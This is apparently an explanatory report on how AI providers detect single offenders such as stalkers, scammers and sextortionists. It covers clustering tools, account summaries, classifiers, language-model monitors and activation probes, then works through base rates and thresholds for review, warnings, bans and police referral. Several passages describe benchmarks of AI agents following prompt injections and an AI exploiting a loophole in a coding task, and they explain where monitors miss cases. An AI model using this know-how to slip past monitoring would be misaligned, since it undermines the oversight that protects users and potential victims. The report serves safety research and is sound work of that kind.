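Anthropic's investigators also compare an account's activity with typical use and look for unusual spikes, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). More than a dozen customers were using the reseller's account, so it exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

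Companies also warn each other. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own service, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that wrote Kenyan political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

Much less would remain of these traces if an offender worked alone and used one account like an ordinary customer.

| Trace | What investigators compare | What a lone offender leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Internet addresses, servers and registration details | A home or phone connection that matches no other suspicious account |
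| Repeated text | Prompts and replies across accounts | At most, several versions of a message in his own history |
| Request rate | Activity against typical use | Usually nothing unusual; heavy use could also come from a student before an exam |
| Tips | Information from companies, police and researchers | A tip only if someone discovers which chatbot he used |
| Links between accounts | New accounts against banned ones | Nothing, unless the provider bans him and he comes back |

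That leaves the content of his conversations. OpenAI focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This protects ordinary users who make similar requests, but a lone offender may need so few interactions that they never form a pattern.

Providers can detect people who work alone. Anthropic banned a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, who was using Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for about 25 million SIM cards. A project of that size takes many technical requests, whereas Daniel needed only one to get a believable message written as if from a stranded student.

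### Clio: sorting conversations into groups

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns of use that nobody had thought to look for, without employees reading through ordinary conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Summarise: a language model records features of each conversation, such as its topic, under instructions to leave out private details.
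2. Group: the system converts each topic into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A method called k-means then assigns every conversation to the group whose average is nearest.
3. Label: a language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary. There can be thousands of groups, so the system also arranges them under broader headings.
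4. Inspect: analysts browse the groups on a map or in a tree, and can colour them by features such as size, growth or safety-classifier scores.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio matched 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Clio's published successes against misuse depended on similar activity across many accounts. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the conversations together led investigators to a network producing spam. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic did not usually ban an account for a single violation of its rule against sexual content, but it banned these accounts because they were coordinating.

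When Anthropic studies ordinary use, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak through Clio, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few. This is because a description of a very small group could identify the people in it, even without their names. But if three men used Claude to track their former partners and had 40 conversations between them, Clio would discard the group before an analyst could see it.

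Anthropic removes this obstacle when it uses Clio to look for misuse. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these safety runs have no minimum group sizes and skip the final privacy check, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The three men could therefore show up in a safety run.

A lone offender would still be hard to find. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for spotting "a single example of extreme misuse", because it identifies patterns across many conversations. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even one that resembles no other.

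Suppose a run sorts 100,000 conversations into 1,000 groups, averaging 100 each. If a stalker asks when a gym's morning class ends, his conversation may be grouped with 99 ordinary ones about gym timetables. If the model reads 20 of the 100 conversations before it writes the label, there is an 80% chance it never reads his. Even if it does, the label will describe what the group has in common, which is gym timetables.

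Clio can still help with lone offenders indirectly, by showing which kinds of conversation the classifiers get wrong. Tamkin and colleagues found that classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. The classifiers also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs, like requests to track someone, contain a lot of personal information. Once a provider has corrected such a mistake, the improved classifier can work on a single conversation.

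### Summarising one account at a time

Hierarchical summarisation, another Anthropic method, usually starts with one user's account. As Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a language model first condenses each request and reply into a short summary of what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads the summaries together, sometimes hundreds of them, and writes a report on the account, rating the potential harm and citing examples so that a reviewer can check the originals.

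Anthropic developed this method in 2024 for computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of an advertising fraud involving thousands of clicks. A single click doesn't give a classifier enough information to distinguish the two, but a report on the whole account might.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the short summaries with the original interactions. For assessing harm, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The account reports were harder to check because they involve more interpretation. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically cover such attempts.

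This method is much better suited than Clio to detecting a lone fraudster. In the earlier romance scam example, an account report would put the notes on the man's savings, the translations and the fake account statement side by side. It could also connect a stalker's questions about a woman's address, her gym and her new partner. But the short summaries might leave out the detail that links those questions, such as her name, and a single alarming request could be missed among hundreds of harmless ones.

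It is unclear whether Anthropic looks for stalkers this way. In August 2025, it was using hierarchical summarisation to monitor computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity, and described the method as useful against influence operations and "other large-scale misuses". It was also using Clio to study how people use Claude, to help decide what safeguards to build.

Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) credited classifiers and both tools with helping investigators find and examine its cases. Anthropic's September 2026 report usually attributes its discoveries to "internal investigations" or "internal detections", so outsiders cannot tell how much either tool contributes today.

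### Measuring severity without an audience

Investigators who find an influence operation (a covert attempt to sway public debate) must then judge how much it matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the scale Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Nimmo reasoned that researchers can rarely measure whether propaganda changed anyone's mind, but they can track whether it reached new communities.

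Category One operations stay within one community on one platform. Categories Two and Three are for wider spread online, Category Four is for coverage in mainstream media, and Category Five is for amplification by celebrities or politicians. An operation reaches Category Six if it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. Anthropic put the Kenyan tweets in Category One and the Bangladeshi fake news in Category Three.

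The scale works less well when an operation also targets individuals. People whom Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two based on how the group distributed its material. That rating does not reflect the danger to a contact who told the fake activist something that could lead to an arrest.

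*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly argues that the Breakout Scale is limited when an operation does not need wide exposure. It proposes a framework that also considers individual conversations between people and AI, but only for influence operations.

Nimmo did not design the scale for blackmail or stalking, and it would put a fatal sextortion case that never left a private chat in Category One, alongside the Kenyan tweets. A severity scale for harm to one person would need to ignore spread and measure how badly that person could be harmed.

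Anthropic considers five kinds of harm when it writes its policies: physical, psychological, economic, and societal harm, and harm to individual autonomy. All except societal harm can happen to one person. Anthropic does not use them as a formal grading system, but a provider could combine them with other information about a case.

| Measure | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Brief embarrassment, or a loss the victim can recover | Death, assault or the loss of life savings |
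| Target | No identifiable person | A named person whose home or routine the offender knows |
| Closeness to action | A vague wish | A date, a journey or a threat ready to send |
| The model's contribution | Information he already had | Something he could not easily have obtained elsewhere |

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers a useful way to combine such measures. Its risk score for people who misuse Claude in cyberattacks adds three parts: the person's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply these parts instead.

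The difference between multiplying and adding the scores matters before anyone has been hurt. Suppose a stalker scores 9 out of 10 for his threat profile, 6 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, because no victim has come forward. Multiplying the scores gives zero, but adding them gives 15 out of 30, which may be enough for someone to look at the case. Guru and colleagues stress that their score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

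Any scale like this would need testing. The two experts in MIT's trial often disagreed about how severe recorded incidents were, and an unfinished conversation would give raters less information than a recorded incident.

### What 832 banned accounts cannot show

Guru and colleagues applied their score to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The results show how published cases can give a distorted picture of misuse (a selection effect).

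The study included an account only if Anthropic had detected it and investigators knew enough about its activity to match it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median account used 16 of these techniques. A man who wants to read his former girlfriend's messages may need only one or two, so even if Anthropic banned him, his account might not contain enough detail for the study.

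The study's percentages therefore describe well-documented bans, not cyber misuse as a whole. Of the banned accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

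Selection effects can be large. Suppose 1,000 accounts belong to organised groups and 1,000 to lone offenders. If a provider detects and bans 50% of the group accounts and 2% of the lone offenders' accounts, it will ban 500 group accounts and 20 lone ones. Lone offenders would hold half of the offending accounts but make up only about 4% of the bans.

The effect can also reinforce itself. Anthropic has used the study's findings to update its detectors for the techniques its highest-risk users favour. The update is sensible, but it will mostly help Anthropic find more people like those it has already caught.

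Providers' choice of topics also affects which cases the public sees. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). Harassment, stalking and sextortion are not among its topics, but their absence is not evidence that they are rare or that Anthropic ignores them.

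### When one conversation is enough

Providers can detect some harms without a large volume of activity. Anthropic compares the images that people upload to its own products with hashes of known child sexual abuse material, so a single upload from a new account can produce a match.

Weapons research can also prompt an investigation before any sign of a campaign. In May 2026, a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could affect how it spreads and evades the immune system.

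The classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, but Anthropic still investigated because of their content and a connection to a military research institute. The investigators followed up on one request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and other models.

These examples suggest that providers partly choose whether to depend on volume, and that they choose separately for each harm. Child abuse images are an easier case than stalking, because a known image is illegal whoever uploads it. Biology is less clear-cut because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the same information can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic still restricts a wide range of biological questions on its most capable models. It accepts that this hinders legitimate researchers because a biological weapon could be catastrophic.

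Ambiguity alone therefore does not explain why a provider would wait for a pattern before investigating stalking or fraud. It could decide that a credible threat to one named person justifies a review after a single conversation. OpenAI reported Darren Zhou's threats against his former girlfriend to the FBI, which shows that a provider can act on a case with one user and one intended victim. But far more people ask about a former partner than about engineering a virus, so reviewing users after a single conversation would probably affect many more innocent people.

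## Recognising a harmful conversation

To review stalking or fraud after a single conversation, a provider first needs software that can find that conversation. Four main kinds of tool can do this, and providers often combine them.

| Tool | Input | Output | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image matching | A picture | Whether it matches a known abusive picture | Very low | Misses new pictures |
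| Classifier | A message, a reply or a picture | A category, usually with a score | Low | Misses harm that depends on context |
| Second language model | Part or all of a conversation, plus written rules | A verdict or score, often with reasons | An extra model call for each check | Trades missed cases for false alarms |
| Probe | The chatbot's internal activity | A score that changes as the chatbot reads and writes | Low once someone has built it | Reacts to the topic instead of the purpose |

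### Matching known images

Image matching compares hashes, which come in two main kinds. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file. A perceptual hash stays similar when a picture is resized, so it finds more copies, but it sometimes matches unrelated pictures. The provider decides how close a match has to be, and a looser setting, like Amazon's for its training data, produces more false positives.

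Neither kind can recognise a newly generated fake. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, therefore wants AI companies to also test their systems on previously unknown abuse material, according to Potapov's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*. Detecting that material requires a classifier.

### Classifiers

Developers train a classifier on examples labelled harmful or harmless, and the classifier then scores new messages or pictures. The provider sets a threshold, and the system flags anything that scores above it.

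Classifiers do well when a request is openly harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The harmful requests included scams, stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The best specialised classifier, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. It took about a fifth of a second per request and cost roughly 13 cents per thousand requests.

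Qwen3Guard also has a middle category, "controversial". When the researchers counted that category as harmless, the detection rate fell to 82.3%.

The test was easier than real use because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests and conversations with several turns. One of their privacy examples asks how to secretly access someone's browsing data. Daniel's request for a message from a student with a broken phone contains nothing so explicit. Potapov likewise argues that a sextortion script may not trigger a content filter, because the harm comes from how the offender uses it elsewhere.

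Image classifiers have a similar difficulty. A holiday photograph of a clothed woman is harmless on its own, and "make the outfit transparent" could be an instruction about a drawing. A classifier has to consider the picture and the instruction together to recognise a nudify request.

### A second model that reads the conversation

A provider can also give a second language model the conversation and a set of written rules, and ask it whether the user broke the rules. This monitor can take earlier messages into account and explain its verdict. It is usually slower than a specialised classifier, and its accuracy depends on the instructions. In the BELLS-O tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 74.5% of the time with a one-line instruction and 84.5% with a longer one, whereas GPT-5.2 did best with the short version.

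*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors that miss fewer cases of misbehaviour tend to raise more false alarms. It tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of which showed an AI system misbehaving. The share of bad cases that a model missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Asking a monitor to quote its evidence reduced misses on open safety violations but sharply increased false alarms.

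Extra training helped mainly with the kind of misbehaviour in the training examples. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero. But it then missed 86% of the cases in which an AI system had exploited a loophole in a coding task. Although the benchmark covers misbehaviour by AI systems rather than by users, these results are a reason to doubt that a monitor trained on phishing would recognise stalking.

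*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) does cover users. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, the user splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. In others, the agent follows an instruction hidden in a web page or email (a prompt injection). The researchers marked the period between the agent's first harmful commitment and its achievement of the harmful goal, then checked whether each monitor's first flag fell within it.

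Monitors that evaluated the agent's actions flagged 78 to 94% of the divided tasks, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Their first flag fell within the marked period in only 33 to 50% of cases, and most of the mistimed flags came too early. A monitor that evaluated the content of the whole conversation flagged 96% of the divided tasks but did little better than chance on hidden instructions.

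The timing of a flag matters because harmful conversations often begin with ordinary questions. If a user asks when a gym opens and later asks how to follow a woman home from it, a flag on the first question is correct only by chance.

Most monitors also flagged 28 to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did no harm. That makes sense for deciding when to interrupt an agent, but a provider looking for stalkers might want those flags, because a man who is refused help finding his former wife may still be looking for her.

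One model wrote every continuation and simulated every tool in this benchmark, and language models also marked where the harm began in the divided tasks. Real offenders and victims may write quite differently.

### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The model produces them anyway, so a probe can score every token (a word or part of a word) with little extra computation.

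The AI company Reflection AI built the Iris Cyber Probe to detect hacking. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe, which has about 350,000 parameters and monitors a model with 501 billion. The researchers divided recorded sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks.

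The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers had set both thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless new sessions. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the main model's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

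The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the probe had specialised training and Kimi K3 had only instructions. When Alfano and colleagues tested both on isolated requests instead of long sessions, the gap nearly disappeared. The probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

The result may not transfer to stalking, sextortion or fraud. An agent that wipes a company's database does the damage during the session, so the probe can detect the commands, but Daniel's message becomes harmful only when he sends it to Maria under Luca's name. A million labelled examples of stalkers' conversations would also be hard to collect, and labellers would often not know what the user did next. Alfano and colleagues expect that each new kind of harm will need its own training data, policies and tests.

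A more basic problem is that probes can flag legitimate requests that share a topic with harmful ones. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 70 pairs. Each pair had one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic, such as spreading malicious software and analysing it after an attack. The probes flagged 94 to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones. They flagged at most 1.2% of a separate set of harmless requests worded to sound dangerous.

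The probes had learned to recognise a risky topic. This would be a serious weakness in a detector for domestic abuse, because victims and offenders discuss the same things. Other kinds of probe in the study blocked fewer legitimate requests but missed many more harmful ones. But when Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs, the average of the two error rates fell to between 4 and 11%. A developer could apply the same method to stalking by pairing an offender's request with a victim's.

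Providers can also run a simple probe on every exchange and send only the ones it flags to a larger classifier, which uses more compute. Anthropic describes such a system, designed to stop people from bypassing its safeguards, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The system refused 0.05% of real requests.

### Tests on scams and harassment

Much of the testing closest to one-to-one harm uses scam conversations. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector that summarises a chat after the first three messages and estimates the threat. It then checks again every five messages if it finds no threat and every two if the threat is high. On 278 conversations covering eight types of scam, it was right 97.8% of the time, with about six mistakes.

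A detector that works well on one set of conversations may not work well on another. Gressel and colleagues tested filters on romance-baiting conversations that stopped before anyone asked for money, and the filters detected none of them. *PreScam* (2026) assembled 11,573 scam conversations from reports from the public, and found that models recognised some cues but struggled to follow how the manipulation escalated. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from another.

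These detectors analyse messages between a scammer and a target. An AI provider usually has the scammer's requests for translations, biographies and replies instead. The scammer may tell the chatbot things he would never tell the target, which could make detection easier, but he may also paste in one message with no explanation.

*Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on language models and harmful content, found that online harassment had received less attention than other harms. Detecting an insult in a public post is a different task from recognising that someone asking politely about a woman's timetable is a person she has blocked.

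### Signals a provider could look for

The following list is a proposal based on the cases in earlier sections. Adnan and colleagues' detector already uses inconsistent identities, urgency, secrecy and requests for money as signs of a scam, but it analysed the target's chat. The other signals are untested as ways to find offenders from their conversations with a chatbot.

| Signal | Harm | Possible innocent explanation | Status |
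|---|---|---|---|
| A named private person, with questions about her home or routine | Stalking | Returning property or serving court papers | Untested proposal |
| The person has refused contact, and the user wants another way to reach her | Stalking | A parent with a court order to see his child | Untested proposal |
| A demand joined to a threat | Sextortion | A victim asking for help with a message she received | Untested proposal |
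| The user writes to a real person under a false identity | Fraud, sextortion | Fiction or security training | Tested in scam chats as part of a wider detector |
| Urgency or secrecy around a payment | Fraud | A real emergency or a surprise gift | Tested in scam chats as part of a wider detector |
| A request to sexualise a photograph of an identifiable person | Sextortion, harassment | An adult editing a picture of herself | Untested proposal |

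A request to sexualise someone's photograph is the clearest signal, because the request is abuse if that person has not consented. It also comes early because, as *Traces of Abuse* (2026) notes, an offender no longer needs contact with the victim before making an intimate image.

For most of the other signals, the detector has to work out who is doing what to whom, because a victim may paste in the same threat that a blackmailer would write.

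### A firm letter to a former partner

Suppose a user writes, "Help me write a firm letter to my ex. I've been patient for months and it can't go on like this." The user could be a stalker whose former girlfriend won't answer him, a victim whose former husband keeps coming to her house, or a divorcing parent whose children keep coming home late.

The next message might make one reading more likely:

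- "She's blocked me, so address it to her office." The user knows that she doesn't want to hear from him and is looking for another route. This points towards stalking, though a parent who has lost contact with his children might also say it.
- "He was outside again last night, and the police told me to keep a copy." This points towards a victim who is collecting evidence.
- "That's four Sundays in a row, and the court order says six o'clock." This points towards a dispute over children.
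- "Mention that I know which train she takes." This is a veiled threat, whatever else the user has said about the relationship.

The chatbot can't verify any of these statements. A stalker may believe that he is the victim, or invent a story about the police. The chatbot also can't tell who the victim is from the sexes of the two people. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) notes that women experience partner violence at higher rates, but that men are also victims, in both same-sex and other-sex relationships.

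The letter's content is easier to judge than the author's character. A letter that asks for all contact to stop, or to go through a lawyer, helps a victim or a parent but is of little use to someone who wants a reply. A letter that insists on a meeting is riskier. The chatbot could therefore ask what the user wants to happen after the former partner reads the letter. Answering would take an honest user a few seconds, and the answer might change how the chatbot judges the letter.

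### Refusing, warning or flagging silently

When a detector flags a conversation, the provider can refuse the request, warn the user, or let the conversation continue and alert its staff. There is little evidence on which response best protects a victim, so the choice depends mostly on how certain the provider is and how serious a mistake would be.

Refusal is best when the output would be harmful whoever asked for it, such as a fake nude of a child or a message telling a woman that the sender knows which train she takes. It withholds that help immediately. But a provider that misjudges an ambiguous request may deny a victim help with a letter she needs. Refusal also doesn't protect the target from an offender who writes the message himself.

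A warning suits uncertain cases because the user can still get help. The chatbot might say that writing to someone who has asked for no contact can be a crime, or that a request for secrecy about a payment is a common sign of fraud. The second warning could help a scam victim who has pasted in their conversation with the scammer. The first would probably do little to stop a man determined to frighten his former wife, since he probably knows already that she doesn't want to hear from him.

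Models are also unreliable at deciding when to step in. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested five models on 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones, with each model deciding at every turn whether to intervene. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 58 of the 240 scams and 19 of the 60 legitimate conversations. Qwen 2.5 7B never intervened. Another model intervened in half of the scams, always before the unsafe request, and had one false alarm. The study didn't test whether victims would listen to the intervention, for example if they had fallen in love with a scammer posing as an investor.

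Silent flagging doesn't interrupt an honest user, and it lets staff review the case before anyone accuses the user. But the user may not know that an employee could read the conversation. The chatbot may also give a stalker his target's address if it keeps answering while the flag waits in a queue.

A provider can set up the same detector for either purpose. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents open-source software that can run a probe either as part of generating the reply, so that it can stop the reply before the next token, or alongside generation, where it only observes and adds no delay. A provider could also combine the responses, for example by refusing to include the line about the train, offering to help with the rest of the letter, and flagging the conversation for review.

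## Rare offenders, false alarms and evidence over time

The number of innocent people's conversations that a provider flags for review depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that belong to offenders.

### How often a flag is right

Bayes' rule combines these numbers to give the precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to offenders:

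precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The first bracket is the share of all accounts that are flagged offenders. The second adds the innocent accounts that the detector flags.

This example uses invented numbers. A provider has one billion users, of whom 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are offenders. Its detector flags 90% of offenders (its recall) and 1% of innocent users (its false-positive rate). That is 9,000 offenders and about 10 million innocent users, so about 0.09% of the flagged users are offenders (its precision). Reviewers would have to read the conversations of roughly 1,100 innocent people for every offender they found.

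The provider could run a second check on the flagged accounts, for example with a larger language model. If this check has a recall of 95%, it keeps 8,550 of the 9,000 offenders. If it also wrongly keeps 0.1% of the innocent accounts, about 10,000 of them remain flagged, and precision rises to about 46%.

But the second check may make similar mistakes to the first. The ten million innocent people who reach it are not typical users, because the first detector has picked out those whose conversations look suspicious, such as novelists and women with violent former partners. If the second check wrongly flags 5% of them, 500,000 innocent accounts remain and precision is only about 1.7%. The provider has to test the second check on accounts that the first one flagged, because a random sample would make it seem more accurate than it is.

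The base rate matters just as much. The table keeps both detectors the same and changes only how common offenders are.

| Offenders among all users | Precision after the first check | After a second check that passes 0.1% of innocent accounts | After a second check that passes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 90% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 46% | 1.7% |
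| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 8% | 0.2% |

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, tested a two-stage system at Microsoft. It looks for eight chatbot behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging a user to invade someone's privacy. A classifier that needs little compute selects suspicious replies, and a language model then judges them. On human-labelled replies, average precision was 76% for the classifier alone, 80% for the language model alone and 86% for the combination. The combination's recall was 76%.

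The gain in precision was modest, perhaps because the two stages probably share some mistakes. Language models produced the classifier's training labels in the same way as the second check's verdicts. The cost saving was much larger, as the first stage cut calls to the language model by about 97% on a broad sample of ordinary conversations.

Precision can be very low in practice. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) looked for users who abuse chatbots and checked a sample of its word list's flags. In the hate category, only 1.3% were correct. The study also compared the word list with a moderation tool's harassment categories across 1.5 million user messages. Both flagged only about 7% of the messages that either one flagged. Requiring two such detectors to agree would remove many false alarms, but it would also miss many real cases that only one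 can detect.

Developers often report false-positive rates per message, which can make a detector sound safer for users than it is. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ has a refusal rate of 0.05% of messages. If a detector wrongly flagged messages at random at that rate, someone who sent 1,000 messages a year would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, the mistakes would probably be concentrated among people who discuss sensitive subjects, so fewer users would be affected, but some would be flagged many times. A false-positive rate per account per year would be more informative.

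### What the published figures measure

The figure of 1 offender in 100,000 users is a placeholder. AI providers publish several numbers that measure other things but could be mistaken for a real base rate.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no number of users or conversations for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals concerned threats against specific people. With close to a billion weekly users, 200 referrals would be about one for every five million users. This rate measures how often OpenAI contacts the police about possible violence. It leaves out offenders whom OpenAI missed or only banned, and it may include innocent people.

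Bans are far more common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts the number at 11.4 million. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use of Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

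Users are very unlikely to have become eight times more dangerous in six months. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that raw incident counts mix how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use AI systems, and how often that use causes harm. Ban totals have the same problem, because a provider that gains users, improves its detectors or enforces a rule more strictly will ban more accounts even if its users behave as before.

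Successful appeals don't measure the false-positive rate either. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and 42,000 after 398,000 appeals in the next six months. Some innocent users never appeal, and the totals leave out the many harmless accounts that Anthropic never flagged.

Reports about child abuse material are another poor substitute. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, but OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content. Its EU suspension figures also need careful reading because they include warnings to users.

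The closest available figure to a base rate is for a different problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Vaswani, *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week*). So a provider can at least try to estimate how common a rare category is, but one-to-one harm is harder to estimate because it often depends on what a user does after the conversation ends.

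A provider could have staff read a random sample of accounts. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of one million accounts would contain about ten offenders, and staff would have to read the conversations of about 999,990 innocent people to find them. Measuring recall would be even harder. In the illustrative example, the first detector misses 1,000 offenders among 990 million unflagged accounts, or about one in a million.

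Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts and over what period. For stalking, the question might be how many of the people that users ask a chatbot about by name are stalked by those users within a year. If the plausible answers differ by more than a factor of 100, analysts should decline to give an estimate. The evidence on one-to-one harm probably can't rule out a rate of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, so a provider should check that its plans would work across that range.

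### How sure a provider should be before it acts

A precision of 1.7% might justify a closer look at an account but not a call to the police. The right threshold depends on what happens if the provider is wrong.

Let p be the probability that a user is an offender, H the harm that an action would prevent if he is, and C the cost of taking that action against an innocent person. The expected benefit of acting is p × H, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

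p × H > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + H) > C. The provider should therefore act when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

The next table applies this to different actions. The units are invented, with 1 as the cost of an unnecessary warning.

| Action | C | H | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Warning to the user | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Ban | 50 | 150 | 25% |
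| Police referral over a vague threat | 1,000 | 250 | 80% |
| Police referral over a specific, imminent threat | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

H includes only the harm the action would prevent, which may be much less than the offender could cause. A warning does very little harm to an innocent user, but a determined stalker may ignore it, so in this table a warning needs stronger evidence than a human review. A review prevents harm only through the stronger action it makes possible, and its main harm is that an employee reads an innocent person's private conversation.

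A wrongly banned user may lose work or a tool he depends on, while a real offender may be able to continue with another chatbot. A police referral can prevent much more harm, but it can also do much more damage. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in detention after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, but his lawyer denies that he is guilty. If the lawyer is right, C includes those 54 days and an order to stay away from the boy, whereas if the accusation is true, H may be the child's life.

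With these thresholds, the first detector's precision of 0.09% would not justify even a human review. A precision of 1.7% would justify only a review. At 46%, the provider could also warn or ban the user, and contact the police if the threat was specific and imminent.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar series of steps, but without numerical thresholds. Trained staff assess flagged activity in context and ban users whose violations are serious enough. OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In the formula, credibility raises p, and imminence can raise H because there may be no time for anyone but the police to step in.

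A provider can ban some users without predicting what they will do next, because they have already broken the rules, for example by asking for a fake nude of a colleague. The decision to contact the police depends much more on what the user is likely to do.

Acting can also harm people whom the provider has identified correctly. In September 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police and gave privacy as its reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The formula can account for this by subtracting the loss of privacy from H. If an action would do a correctly identified person more harm than good, no level of certainty would justify it on that person's behalf.

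Another difficulty is that C and H usually fall on different people. A wrongly banned user can complain or take his money elsewhere, but a stalker's target may not be a customer and may never learn that the provider could have helped. Enforcement can also cost the provider revenue. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules, for various reasons, accounted for an estimated 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

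In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson PC asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of not reporting a user, or only for the risk of reporting too many. The firm is looking into a case against OpenAI, so it has an interest in the answer. But the question is fair, because a company that underestimates H will set all its thresholds too high.

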